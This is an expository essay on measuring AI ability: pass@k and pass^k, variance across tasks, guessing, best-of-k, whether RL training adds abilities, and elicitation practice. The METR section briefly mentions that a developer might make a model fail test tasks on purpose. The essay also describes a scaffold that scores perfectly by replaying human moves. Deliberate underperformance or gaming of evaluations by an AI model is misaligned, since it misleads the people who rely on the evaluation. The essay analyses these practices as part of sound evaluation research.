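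Two models can both score 50% on the same tasks. One has a 50% chance of solving each task on any attempt. The other always solves the same half and always fails the rest, so repeating the tasks gives no new information about it. The score alone doesn't show which model is which. The first is useful to people who can retry and check the answers, and the second to people who can find out in advance which tasks it solves.

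For a given average, differences in p between tasks always lower pass@k and raise pass^k (for k above 1). It is therefore a mistake to apply the formulas to the benchmark's average, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. The evaluator has to compute the statistic for each task and then average the results. The variance of p across tasks, which measures how much they differ, equals pass^2 minus the square of pass@1. It is 0 for the first model in the table and 0.25, the largest possible value, for the second.

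Real results lie between the two cases. On τ-bench's 115 retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of attempts, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents three times on each of 284 tasks, which involved answering questions about a codebase, writing tests or reorganising code. GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's Codex software, averaged 43.5% per attempt and passed 29.2% of the tasks all three times, compared with the 8% expected if every task had been equally hard for it.

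The drop from 43.5% to 29.2% is a sign of inconsistency, as Raghavendra and colleagues say, but the same two numbers also show a good deal of consistency. Since 29.2 is about two-thirds of 43.5, about two-thirds of the model's successes were on tasks that it passed every time. A falling pass^k curve shows that some tasks have success rates between 0 and 1, and how fast it falls indicates how many.

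### Why more attempts keep helping

*Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper by Brown and colleagues, studied repeated sampling in its own right. It used "coverage" to mean the share of tasks solved by at least one attempt, which is the same measure as pass@k. On a set of real software faults, an open model's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. On several benchmarks, coverage grew roughly as a power law, so multiplying the number of attempts brought a predictable gain.

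This was puzzling because the formula for a single task predicts a much faster decline. The chance that a task is still unsolved after k attempts is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially. In 2025 Schaeffer and colleagues attributed the difference to the mix of tasks. The average across tasks falls slowly if the benchmark has enough tasks that the model very rarely solves.

Chen and colleagues give three example problems, which Codex solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. After 10 attempts, Codex has almost certainly solved the first, and it has an 84% chance of having solved the second and a 5% chance of having solved the third. After 100 attempts, only the third is still in doubt, at 39%, and 1,000 attempts raise that to 99%. Solving a given problem goes from unlikely to nearly certain over a fairly narrow range in the number of attempts, but these ranges are far apart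 for different problems, so the average across problems keeps rising.

The unsolved share nearly follows a power law if the tasks' success rates, p, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The expected share still unsolved after k attempts is then the average of (1 − p)ᵏ over that range, which is 1/(k + 1). The unsolved share is therefore 10% after 9 attempts, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. More generally, if the share of tasks with a success rate below x is proportional to xᵇ when x is small, the unsolved share eventually falls in proportion to 1/kᵇ. With b = 0.5, halving the number of unsolved tasks then takes four times as many attempts.

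A smooth coverage curve is therefore mainly evidence about the range of difficulty in the benchmark. It doesn't show that the model improves as attempts accumulate, since each task's p stays the same. It is also unsafe to extend the curve far beyond the data, because the later part depends on the tasks with the lowest success rates, which are the hardest to estimate from a limited number of attempts. If the model's success rate on some tasks is effectively zero, the curve flattens below 100%.

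### Two models with nearly the same average

The most detailed recent results come from Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 office-work tasks introduced in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026). The tasks cover retail, travel, car insurance, IT support at a bank, and IT and staff support at a consulting firm. In each task, a second AI model plays a customer or an employee who wants something, such as a refund or access to a program. The agent has to ask for missing details, follow the company's written policy and change the right records. Software then compares the company's database with the one correct result, and any missing, wrong or extra change counts as failure. In 30 of the tasks, the agent's last message also has to meet a set requirement.

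Li and colleagues gave each of 18 models 20 attempts at every task and reset the database before each attempt. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 as reported | Tasks passed 20 times out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 241 (47.5%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 128 (25.2%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 231 (45.6%) |
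| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 68 (13.4%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 10.93% | 38 (7.5%) |

The success rates of GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 per attempt differ by less than one percentage point, well within the margin of error. Kimi-K3 solved 476 of the tasks at least once but only 68 every time, while Astra solved 360 at least once and 231 every time. Kimi-K3's results therefore varied between attempts on 408 tasks, about 80% of the benchmark, and Astra's on 129, about 25%. Kimi-K3 is closer to the coin-tossing model in the invented example, and Astra is closer to the model that reliably solves half the tasks.

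On the possible-outcome account, Kimi-K3 can do 116 more tasks than Astra. If ability requires near-perfect reliability, Astra can do 163 more than Kimi-K3. The two models tie on pass@1. Both counts use the same 20,280 attempts, so more testing of this kind would not settle which model can do more of this work.

The two right-hand columns differ because Li and colleagues calculated pass^20 by raising each task's success rate to the 20th power, so a task with 19 successes out of 20 still contributes 0.95²⁰, or 0.36. They knew this method is biased upward but chose it because the unbiased estimator gives zero to every task with even one failure and so hardly separates weak models. Their method raises Kimi-K3's figure from 13.4% to 17.6%. The figure for Claude Opus 5 is exactly 241 out of 507, which suggests that they counted only the tasks with no failures there. The counts in the last column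 are therefore safer to compare.

Even these counts overstate reliability somewhat, since a model with a 90% success rate on a task would pass it 20 times in a row about 12% of the time. Technical faults, such as a failed connection to the model, can also make a model look less reliable than it is, because they count as failed attempts. If they occurred in 1% of attempts, a flawless model would have a pass^20 of 82%.

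The 20 attempts at a task differ in the simulated customer's wording as well as in the agent's own random draws. An audit by Li and colleagues flagged about 6% of the customer's later messages as containing unsupported or contradictory claims, though human reviewers confirmed only around half of the flagged messages they checked. Some of the inconsistency across attempts may therefore come from the customer. That would be a flaw in a test of the model's own randomness, but real customers vary too, and a company would want to know whether the agent can handle that variation.

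### More attempts are not more tasks

Twenty attempts at each of 507 tasks make 10,140 results per model, and one might expect a very small margin of error. But attempts at the same task share its difficulty, so they don't count as 10,140 separate pieces of evidence about office work. Milletarì and Kundu divide the uncertainty into two parts. If a benchmark has M tasks drawn at random from some larger population, with N attempts at each, the variance of its average score is

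(τ² + q/N) / M

Here τ² is the variance of p between tasks, and q is the average of p(1 − p), the variance due to chance in a single attempt. More attempts per task shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both. In their simulated example, the average success rate was 48% over 20 tasks with 20 attempts each. The correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points, but treating the 400 attempts as separate tasks gave 2.5 points.

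This error sometimes appears in published results. SWE Atlas gives GPT-5.4 a margin of 3.3 points either side of its score, calculated from individual attempts. If the score is used to estimate performance on similar tasks outside the benchmark, the margin should be between 4.5 and 5.2 points. That range can be worked out from the share of tasks the model passed three times out of three, which limits how much the tasks can have differed in difficulty. If the question concerns only the benchmark's 284 tasks, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty, and repeating them is the right way to get a more precise answer.

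### Guessing

Random answers to a question with four options are right a quarter of the time. After 10 attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. A program that only guesses at random would therefore have a pass@10 of 94% on a test made up of these questions, and 99.9% on a true-or-false test.

Comparing a pass@k score with chance is misleading unless the evaluator raises the chance baseline to account for all k attempts. A pass@10 of 95% looks high next to the 25% that guessing yields on one attempt, but guessing yields 94% over ten. A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest would score 62.5% on pass@1 and 97% on pass@10, only three points above a model that guesses every answer ten times.

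Pass^k removes most of this inflation. The chance of guessing right 10 times in a row is about one in a million, so the model that can answer half the questions has a pass^10 of almost exactly 50%. This works only if the guesses change between attempts. If a model always picks the second option on questions it can't answer, its pass^k on those questions stays at about 25% unless the evaluator shuffles the options between attempts.

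Guessing is a smaller problem when there are more possible answers. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 100 random guesses have about a 10% chance of including it. For a program or a proof, the chance is negligible, as the random-token model UNIFORM showed. But a model seldom guesses uniformly. It may narrow the answer down to a few likely numbers without being able to solve the problem, and then repeated sampling will quickly find the right one. Reading the model's reasoning, where there is any, is probably the best way to tell such a case from a real solution.

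### Three things called best-of-k

Best-of-k means making k attempts and keeping the best one. The term covers procedures that require very different things from the user, and only some of these procedures give the user anything.

One procedure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if any of k attempts matches the right answer, which the evaluator already knows. Chen and colleagues describe it as choosing the best sample with the help of an oracle that has seen the tests. Someone who asks a model for a diagnosis or a legal opinion 20 times, and gets one right answer and 19 wrong ones, has no such oracle. A high pass@20 shows that the right answer is among the model's likely outputs, but she can't use it until she can tell which one it is.

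Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training on correct functions, solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with a single attempt at each. With 100 attempts at each, and the evaluator's tests to choose among them, it solved 77.5%. Chen and colleagues also chose among the attempts without the tests, by taking the program whose tokens had the highest average log-probability under the model, and this solved 44.5%. Choosing by log-probability therefore achieved about a sixth of the gain, and the rest depended on tests that a user might not have.

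Thinkingbox is a harder case because its failures usually look like successes. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent ended the conversation normally after changing something in the database, and in 67% the last tool response also contained no error message. A customer would usually have had no reason to ask for another try. Retrying might also have made things worse, since 43% of the failures left unwanted changes, and a real company can't reset its database between attempts as the benchmark does. Kimi-K3's 93.89% measures how often at least one of 20 fresh starts succeeds, so a customer couldn't get that rate by asking 20 times.

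The second procedure uses a verifier that the user also has, such as a proof checker or her own test suite. Here repeated sampling does yield a usable ability, though it belongs to the model and the verifier together. The model in the programming example needs 50 attempts on average to produce a working program, which may cost a few dollars if software runs the tests. If a person has to spend ten minutes reading each program, the checking takes more than eight hours, and she could perhaps have written the program herself in that time.

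The verifier also has to reject wrong answers reliably. If the user's tests accept 1 in 100 wrong programs and the model writes a correct program in 2% of attempts, another 0.98% of attempts will produce a wrong program that passes, so about a third of the accepted programs will be wrong. More attempts don't lower that share, because they produce correct and falsely accepted programs in the same proportion. They can even make a useless model look capable, since a model that never writes a correct program would still have a 63% chance of passing these tests at least once in 100 attempts.

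In the remaining procedure, majority vote, the user makes k attempts and takes the most common answer. She doesn't need a verifier, only a way to tell when two answers are the same. With enough attempts, the vote almost always picks the answer the model is most likely to give, so it works if that answer is right. On a yes-or-no question that the model gets right 60% of the time, a vote among 11 attempts is right 75% of the time and a vote among 101 is right about 98% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same votes are right 25% and about 2% of the time.

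When there are more than two possible answers, the right one wins the vote if it is more common than any single wrong one. If a model is right 20% of the time and its errors are scattered, the right answer can win every vote. Long outputs such as programs rarely match word for word, so the user would have to compare what the programs do when run on the same inputs.

A successful majority vote shows a more usable ability than a high pass@k does, because anyone can get the answer by sampling repeatedly and taking the most common response. It also fits the dispositional account, since the right answer wins only if the model has a stable tendency to give it. The possible-outcome account treats rare and common correct answers alike, so it can't explain why voting returns only the common ones.

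### What repetition leaves unchanged

Every formula here takes p as given, and p is specific to a task and its background conditions. Repeating the task shows how the model's results vary under those conditions. It is weak evidence of what happens when the conditions change, and recent tests suggest that such a change can have a much larger effect than a few retries.

Lia and Roy Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, added up to four hazards to each of 618 everyday app tasks, such as changing a password or paying a friend. For example, someone other than the user might send a message that contradicts her instructions, or an action might fail without any sign of whether it had taken effect. The instruction and the correct result stayed the same. Across 16 models, the average success rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3% when all the hazards were present. Of the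 13 models that made four attempts, 12 solved a smaller share of the tasks in four attempts with the hazards than in one attempt without them. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93% of the tasks in one attempt without the hazards, but only 44% in four attempts with them.

Language has a similar effect. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) translated a test of AI agents from English into ten languages and counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. All seven agents did worse in translation, by 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points. The extra attempts didn't make up the loss for most agents, because they failed the same tasks every time.

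Some of these persistent failures are caused by faults in the task or its scoring rather than by the model. Caciolai and colleagues attribute 55% of the gap to real failures by the agents, 35% to faults in the translation and 10% to errors in the scoring. If a translation drops the detail that identifies the right answer, a competent agent may fail however many times it tries. Repeated sampling averages out random variation in the model's answers, but a fault in the task is the same each time, so the evaluator has to read the task to find it.

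## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or make existing ones likelier?

Repeating a task doesn't change the model, but training does, and so changes its success rates. Much of models' recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether this training gives models new abilities or only makes them more likely to use abilities they already have. Both sides cite pass@k results, so the dispute is a good test of whether that statistic measures ability.

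In RLVR, the model makes several attempts at each training problem, and software checks the final answers. In a widely used version called GRPO, a correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. If 2 of 8 attempts are correct, each correct one scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm then changes the parameters to make the tokens in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less probable. If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (Le, Hua and Chawla, 2026) calls this a fundamental failure of the method. If the model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, only about one in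 1,250 groups of eight attempts will contain a success.

Training a model with GRPO on one problem can also change its success rate on others, because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. GRPO could therefore add new abilities, even though it can reward only solutions that the model has already produced.

### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before this training, called base models, with the same models after it. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from school word problems to the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest with 30 problems. Other tests covered programming and questions about images. The largest k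 was usually 128, 256 or 1,024.

The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them, typically when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark of scientific and mathematical problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. On the AIME, one trained model started nearly 30 points ahead but lost its lead.

A separate experiment tracked a 7-billion-parameter model during GRPO training on 2,000 competition problems.

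| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already reach but adds no new ones, and that it narrows the range of problems the model can solve. On the AIME, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. The base model was also fairly likely to write the trained model's solutions, though this check covered only two problems.

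The paper's own results include some exceptions. In a list of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model had missed, but it failed on four that the base model had solved. On the MATH500 benchmark, all six training algorithms tested raised pass@256 slightly, from 96.2% to between 96.4% and 97.4%. On 500 problems, that is a gain of one to six, which is too small to show that training adds abilities but does show that the narrowing isn't universal.

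They found a different pattern with distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one. The distilled model they tested scored well above its base model at every k.

### Accuracy and capability

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes accuracy from capability, which diverge in these results. Accuracy is a model's success rate in one attempt, averaged over the questions. Capability is whether the distribution of responses the model can generate includes a correct answer.

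Taken literally, the second definition covers nearly everything, as the weaker possible-outcome account does. Kim and colleagues therefore count a question as within the distribution only if the model's success rate on it exceeds a small threshold, ε, typically between 0.001 and 0.01. This makes their notion of capability the possible-outcome account with a minimum success rate. In their experiments, they treat a question as outside the distribution if all 256 attempts fail, which gives 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 0.012. They also use the name "pass@k capability" for ordinary pass@k.

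Training can raise a model's accuracy while reducing its capability. Suppose a base model solves one question in 30% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Accuracy across the two questions rises from 16% to 45%. But the trained model's pass@k can't exceed 50%, while the base model's approaches 100% as k grows and overtakes the trained model's at k = 7.

Kim and colleagues found much the same pattern in two small Qwen models. RLVR raised the success rate by 36.6 percentage points on training questions that the 1.5-billion-parameter base model had answered correctly in 65 to 128 of 256 attempts, but by 0.6 points on those it had answered correctly in 1 to 4. In the test set, about 17% of the questions with 1 to 4 successes before training had none afterward. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the way GRPO learns. A hard question usually contributes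 nothing to an update, while easier questions in the same batch change the parameters that all questions share. Those changes can make a correct answer to the hard question even less likely.

In another of their experiments, further training of the base model on its own correct solutions raised its test accuracy only from 62.6% to 63.4%. Training it on the RLVR model's correct solutions raised accuracy to 74.2%, almost level with the RLVR model's 74.8%. They infer that RLVR had produced better responses absent from the base model's distribution. This is compatible with unchanged capability, because capability is measured by how many questions a model can answer, not by how many ways it can answer them. The inference is also indirect, since the base model might already have produced such solutions, but too rarely for many to appear in its own training set.

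### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Lucky guesses can also inflate the base model's pass@k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model solved. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such school word problems, and to 5 of the 6 such AIME problems they could judge. The base models also caught up in programming, where it is very hard to pass a full set of tests by guessing. Lucky answers therefore can't explain the whole result.

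*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as successful only if both the final answer and the chain of thought, the reasoning written out before it, are correct. A model that gets the right answer in 20 of 1,024 attempts, but never by sound reasoning, passes at k = 1,024 on ordinary pass@k but fails on CoT-Pass@K.

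They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with a version trained by RLVR. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. On the stricter measure, the trained model kept a clear lead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger for the 2025 contest, which was held too late for its problems to be in the base model's training data. The lead was less clear on two easier benchmarks. There was none on Minerva, perhaps because it includes physics and free-form answers, while the training problems all had whole-number answers.

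RLVR can improve reasoning even though its reward depends only on the answer. Wen and colleagues explain this by assuming that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose sound reasoning succeeds 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10%, and a fifth of the attempts are sound. The average reward is then 0.26. Sound attempts earn on average 0.64 more than this and flawed ones 0.16 less, so the update makes sound reasoning more likely. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the same process can reinforce a habit of bad reasoning that happens to produce right answers.

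For the stricter measure, Wen and colleagues had a smaller language model check each solution several times, and they inspected some of its verdicts by hand. If this judge sometimes accepts flawed reasoning, it probably raises the base model's score more than the trained model's, since more of the base model's right answers come from such reasoning. The true gap would then be larger than the measured one. The true gap would be smaller if the judge rejects sound but untidy reasoning, which probably lowers the base model's score more. The result is good evidence that pass@k overstates how many AIME problems a base model can solve with sound reasoning, but the base model might still catch up with more than 1,024 attempts.

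### Longer training

Another reply is that earlier experiments stopped too soon and used too narrow a range of problems. In 2025, researchers at Nvidia published ProRL, a method for much longer training on varied tasks. They reported that a model trained this way solved some tasks on which its base model failed at every k they tried.

In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL model with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Four of the researchers had also worked on ProRL, so the test was not fully independent. On three types of puzzle, including graph colouring, the first version still solved more than the base model at the largest number of attempts reported. But on a harder set of graph-colouring puzzles, where the first version solved 96% in one attempt and the base model 12%, both solved 100% with 2,048 attempts.

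Across 3,404 questions, the second ProRL version solved 48 that the base model never solved and failed 175 that the base model solved. Thirty-nine of the 48 gains were outside mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 93.3% of the problems within 8,192 attempts, and the first ProRL version solved 83.3%. ProRL therefore seems to extend what a model can solve on some kinds of task, but there were far more losses than gains across the 3,404 questions.

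Some gains and losses will be due to chance. If a model solves a question once in 1,000 attempts on average, it will fail all 1,024 attempts about 36% of the time, so two tests of the same model would disagree about that question 46% of the time. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so it doesn't explain 175 against 48.

### The dispute in 2026

More recent work hasn't settled the question, but it has made some of the disagreements more precise. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems its base model could solve and gained 5.4%. The total alone would hide most of that change. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) concludes more generally that a model may still have gained something when its pass@256 falls. In its experiments, some problems that the base model had failed to solve became solvable,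 including some outside the training set. Restricting the training updates to the hardest group of problems raised pass@256 above the base model's level.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a report by practitioners, supports the opposite view. Given 64 attempts at each of 30 problems, their base model solved 20 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. They cancelled a longer training run because of this result. They admit that 30 problems is a small sample and that they never tested a recipe like ProRL.

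The strongest argument that making existing abilities likelier can amount to adding a new one concerns problems with several steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* trained models only on single operations in invented symbolic systems, such as adding forward and backward movements with letters standing for digits. It then tested them on chains of two to five operations. The base models had failed some of these problems in all 128 attempts. After training, 22.6% of those problems had a success rate of at least 12.5%, and the average success rate among that 22.6% was about 60%.

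Reinforcement learning can make a model much more likely to solve a problem by making it more reliable at each step, because the probabilities multiply. If a model gets each of five independent steps right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. Raising the rate for each step to 70% raises the total to 17%. It could be argued that the base model already had the ability, since it would probably succeed within 1,000 attempts, but this argument gets weaker as the number of steps grows. With 20 steps at 30% each, the base model would need about 29 billion attempts on average, while a model that gets each step right 95% of the time would solve the problem in 36% of attempts.

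*Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that even where an RLVR-trained model's predictions differ most from its base model's, its preferred token was usually already among the base model's leading candidates. This fits the view that RLVR selects among existing options. But a long solution may depend on many such choices, and modestly raising the probability of each can make a solution common that the base model would almost never produce.

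Evidence from models' internals is also mixed. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes the final output distribution but not the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that training "appears to construct from scratch". One of these features responds to a standard phrase for announcing the final answer, and another responds to phrases such as "we can write". These two features could reflect habits of presentation as easily as new mathematical skills.

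*Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that asking whether reinforcement learning creates new capabilities is ill-posed unless the model's starting point is specified. It describes that starting point by whether the model ever reaches complete solutions and whether it has mastered the individual steps. In its synthetic experiments, training on final answers helped only models that already reached some complete solutions, and mastery of the steps alone was not enough. This makes the conflicting results easier to reconcile, since different studies started from models in different states. Most of these studies also used fairly small models, usually with at most 32 billion parameters because of the cost, according to Wen and colleagues, so the results may not carry over to the largest training runs.

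### From one attempt in 10,000 to one in two

Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2. Whether researchers would call this a new ability depends heavily on how many attempts they give the base model.

| Study | Attempts per problem | Chance that the base model succeeds at least once |
|---|---|---|
| *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* | 128 | 1.3% |
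| Kim and colleagues | 256 | 2.5% |
| Yue and colleagues | up to 1,024 | up to 10% |
| Wu and colleagues | up to 16,384 | up to 81% |

With 128 attempts, the solution would almost always look new. With 16,384, it would usually look like one that the base model already had.

On the weaker possible-outcome account, the model could already solve the problem before training, so training added no ability. If the account includes a probability floor, the answer depends on where the floor is set. Training added the ability if the floor is 0.01, but the model already had it if the floor is 0.00001. On the orthodox version, which requires reliable success under some set of conditions, the model may lack the ability even after training, since a success rate of 1 in 2 is hardly reliable.

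Under the conditional account, we need to know whether the model was trying to solve the problem in the 9,999 failed runs. If it was trying every time, then before training it would almost certainly have failed if it tried, and training has greatly improved its ability. But suppose it made a real attempt in only 1 run in 5,000, perhaps because it usually wandered off the question, and succeeded in half of those attempts. If it now tries every time and still succeeds in half, training has made it more likely to try without changing its ability. Pass@k doesn't distinguish these cases, so someone would have to examine the failed runs.

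On a dispositional account, ability comes in degrees, and the change is a large increase in it. Calling the ability "new" means only that it has crossed a threshold somebody chose. In the simplest form of item response theory, the increase corresponds to a rise of about 9.2 in the model's ability score if the question's difficulty is held fixed. The account also requires evidence from other problems, because the model might have memorised this solution during training.

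Much of the dispute is nevertheless empirical. Experiments can show which problems a model solves more often after training and which less often, whether its reasoning is sound, whether the gains extend to new problems, and whether longer training changes the balance of gains and losses. The evidence so far supports Yue and colleagues' claim that common forms of RLVR often reduce coverage at large k, but it counts against the stronger claim that such training never lets a model solve, in practice, a problem it couldn't before.

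Other parts of the dispute are about what counts as an "ability". Yue and colleagues treat a problem as within a model's potential if any of k attempts succeeds, while *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* treats a model as lacking the capability if extensive sampling finds no solution. These standards are almost the same in form, but they lead to different conclusions, mainly because people disagree about how many attempts are enough and whether reliably combining old steps is a new ability. More data on success rates won't resolve either disagreement. The rates do show how much training helps someone who can reliably check answers. That person would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of a solution before training and five after it.

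## Testing with the best prompt and the best setup

Evaluators can often raise a model's success rate substantially without changing its parameters. They can reword the prompt, add worked examples, supply tools or write a better scaffold. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes an experiment in which Robocurve had OpenAI's Astra control robotic arms and stand three bottles upright. Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software. Robocurve then added tools that let the model adjust its speed and send several commands at once, and it succeeded in 10 of 10. If the new software had made no difference and the five failures had fallen at random among the 20 attempts, the chance of all five occurring with the original software would have been less than 2%.

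Evaluators look for such improvements and report the best result they find because, on the orthodox analysis, reliable success under one set of background conditions is enough. An evaluator who averages the results from 20 prompts is instead measuring how well the model does with a typical prompt.

### METR's guidelines

In 2024 METR, formerly ARC Evals, published an early set of example guidelines for elicitation. The aim is a score that represents what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work, without the evaluator having to do all of it. METR gives several reasons for wanting this. Someone might steal the model, or download it if the developer publishes it, and then fine-tune it (train it a little further). Users of a popular model will try many approaches that no evaluator thought of. The developer might also have adjusted the model so that it fails the particular tasks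 in the test.

Evaluators who follow the guidelines need a development set of tasks, on which they can experiment freely, and a test set, from which they take the reported score. They first make sure the model follows instructions, can use the command line, writes out its reasoning and has some way to manage long tasks. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, they use the one that performs best. They then read the failed attempts on the development set and sort them by cause.

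| Cause of failure | Example | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: unrelated to the underlying capability, with an easy fix that works for nearly all tasks | A bug cuts off the task instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix it and rerun, patch it and let the model continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real: no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure, after an honest effort to fix it on the development set |
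| Tradeoff: easy to fix for one kind of task, but the fix may do harm elsewhere | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or work on it with the development set and leave what remains |

METR suggests that a failure is spurious, and comes from a model's habits, if an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct the mistake, and if the mistake recurs, mostly in the same direction. For example, a model that always assumes a task is easier than it is has a bad habit, which a little training could probably correct. If the model sometimes overestimates the difficulty and sometimes underestimates it, its judgment is poor, and METR would call the failure real.

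Counting spurious failures as successes can overstate what a model would do. Suppose a model passes 40 of 100 test runs, refuses in 25, loses 10 to software crashes and makes real errors in the other 25. If the 35 refusals and crashes count as successes, the score is 75%. But the model made real errors in 25 of the 65 runs that went ahead, so it would presumably make some in the other 35. Fixing the causes of the refusals and crashes and rerunning those 35 would probably give an overall score of about 62%. An evaluator worried about dangerous abilities may accept the higher figure, because underestimating the danger is the worse mistake, but that figure would be misleading in an advertisement.

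At the end, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally another team then tries to find one. METR acknowledged that it had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method or confirmed that the kinds of failure behave as described, and it called its recommendations informed guesses. Its label "real" is also too strong, because it covers failures that could have been prevented with better tools, if those tools would have taken a lot of labour to build. A model that fails in this way may still have the ability.

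### When the prompt supplies the answer

An unrestricted search over prompts will eventually find one that contains the answer. The table shows a series of prompts for the question of how many zeros there are at the end of 100!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. Each zero requires a factor of 10, which is 2 × 5. The product has more factors of 2 than of 5, so the number of zeros equals the number of factors of 5. There are 20 multiples of 5 up to 100, and four of them (25, 50, 75 and 100) contribute a second 5, so the answer is 24.

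| Prompt | Text added to the question | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | Everything |
| B | "Reason step by step and check your work." | Everything |
| C | "Each zero comes from a factor of 10." | Realise that the factors of 5 matter, and count them |
| D | "Count the factors of 5." | Count them, including the second 5 in numbers such as 25 |
| E | "Divide by 5, divide by 25, and add the results." | Two divisions and a sum |
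| F | "The answer is 24." | Copy the answer |

A model that succeeds with prompt A has solved the problem, but if it succeeds only with prompt F, it has copied a number. It is harder to say at which prompt between them success stops reflecting the model's own ability.

Under one possible rule, from METR's guidelines, evaluators may add advice to every prompt if a model fails without it and it would help with tasks in general, such as the current date or how the model's tools work. If the model lacks a hint specific to one task, the failure counts as real. Prompt B is acceptable under this rule, and prompts C to F are not. But evaluators could also add the answer key for the whole test to every prompt, and the text would still be the same for all tasks. To prevent this, whoever writes the general advice must not know the test questions.

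ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. With the launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation released an extreme version of the answer key, a scaffold that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying the moves of human players. UNIFORM, the random-token model, would also get a perfect score with it. ARC Prize therefore keeps scores on the public games off its official leaderboard and tests models on unpublished games.

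Under another rule, which METR uses to identify bad habits, evaluators may correct whatever an attentive person with no expertise and no special knowledge of the task could correct. Many people know where the zeros in a number come from, so prompt C is a borderline case, but only someone who can solve the problem is likely to write prompt E. The result therefore depends on which people the evaluator has in mind. A trained chemist who wants to misuse a model can give it hints that a novice can't. An evaluator who is concerned about chemists should allow those hints, and her conclusion will then be about what a chemist can do with the model.

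Harding and Sharadin would exclude prompts like F with their behavioural test for trying, since a model that copies isn't directed at solving the problem. When applying the test, the evaluator must change the question and leave the added text as it was. If she changes 100 to 200 and leaves "The answer is 24" in place, a copying model still answers 24, and she can tell that it is copying. But if a program writes the correct answer into each prompt, the new prompt will contain 49, and the model will answer 49 and appear to respond to the question.

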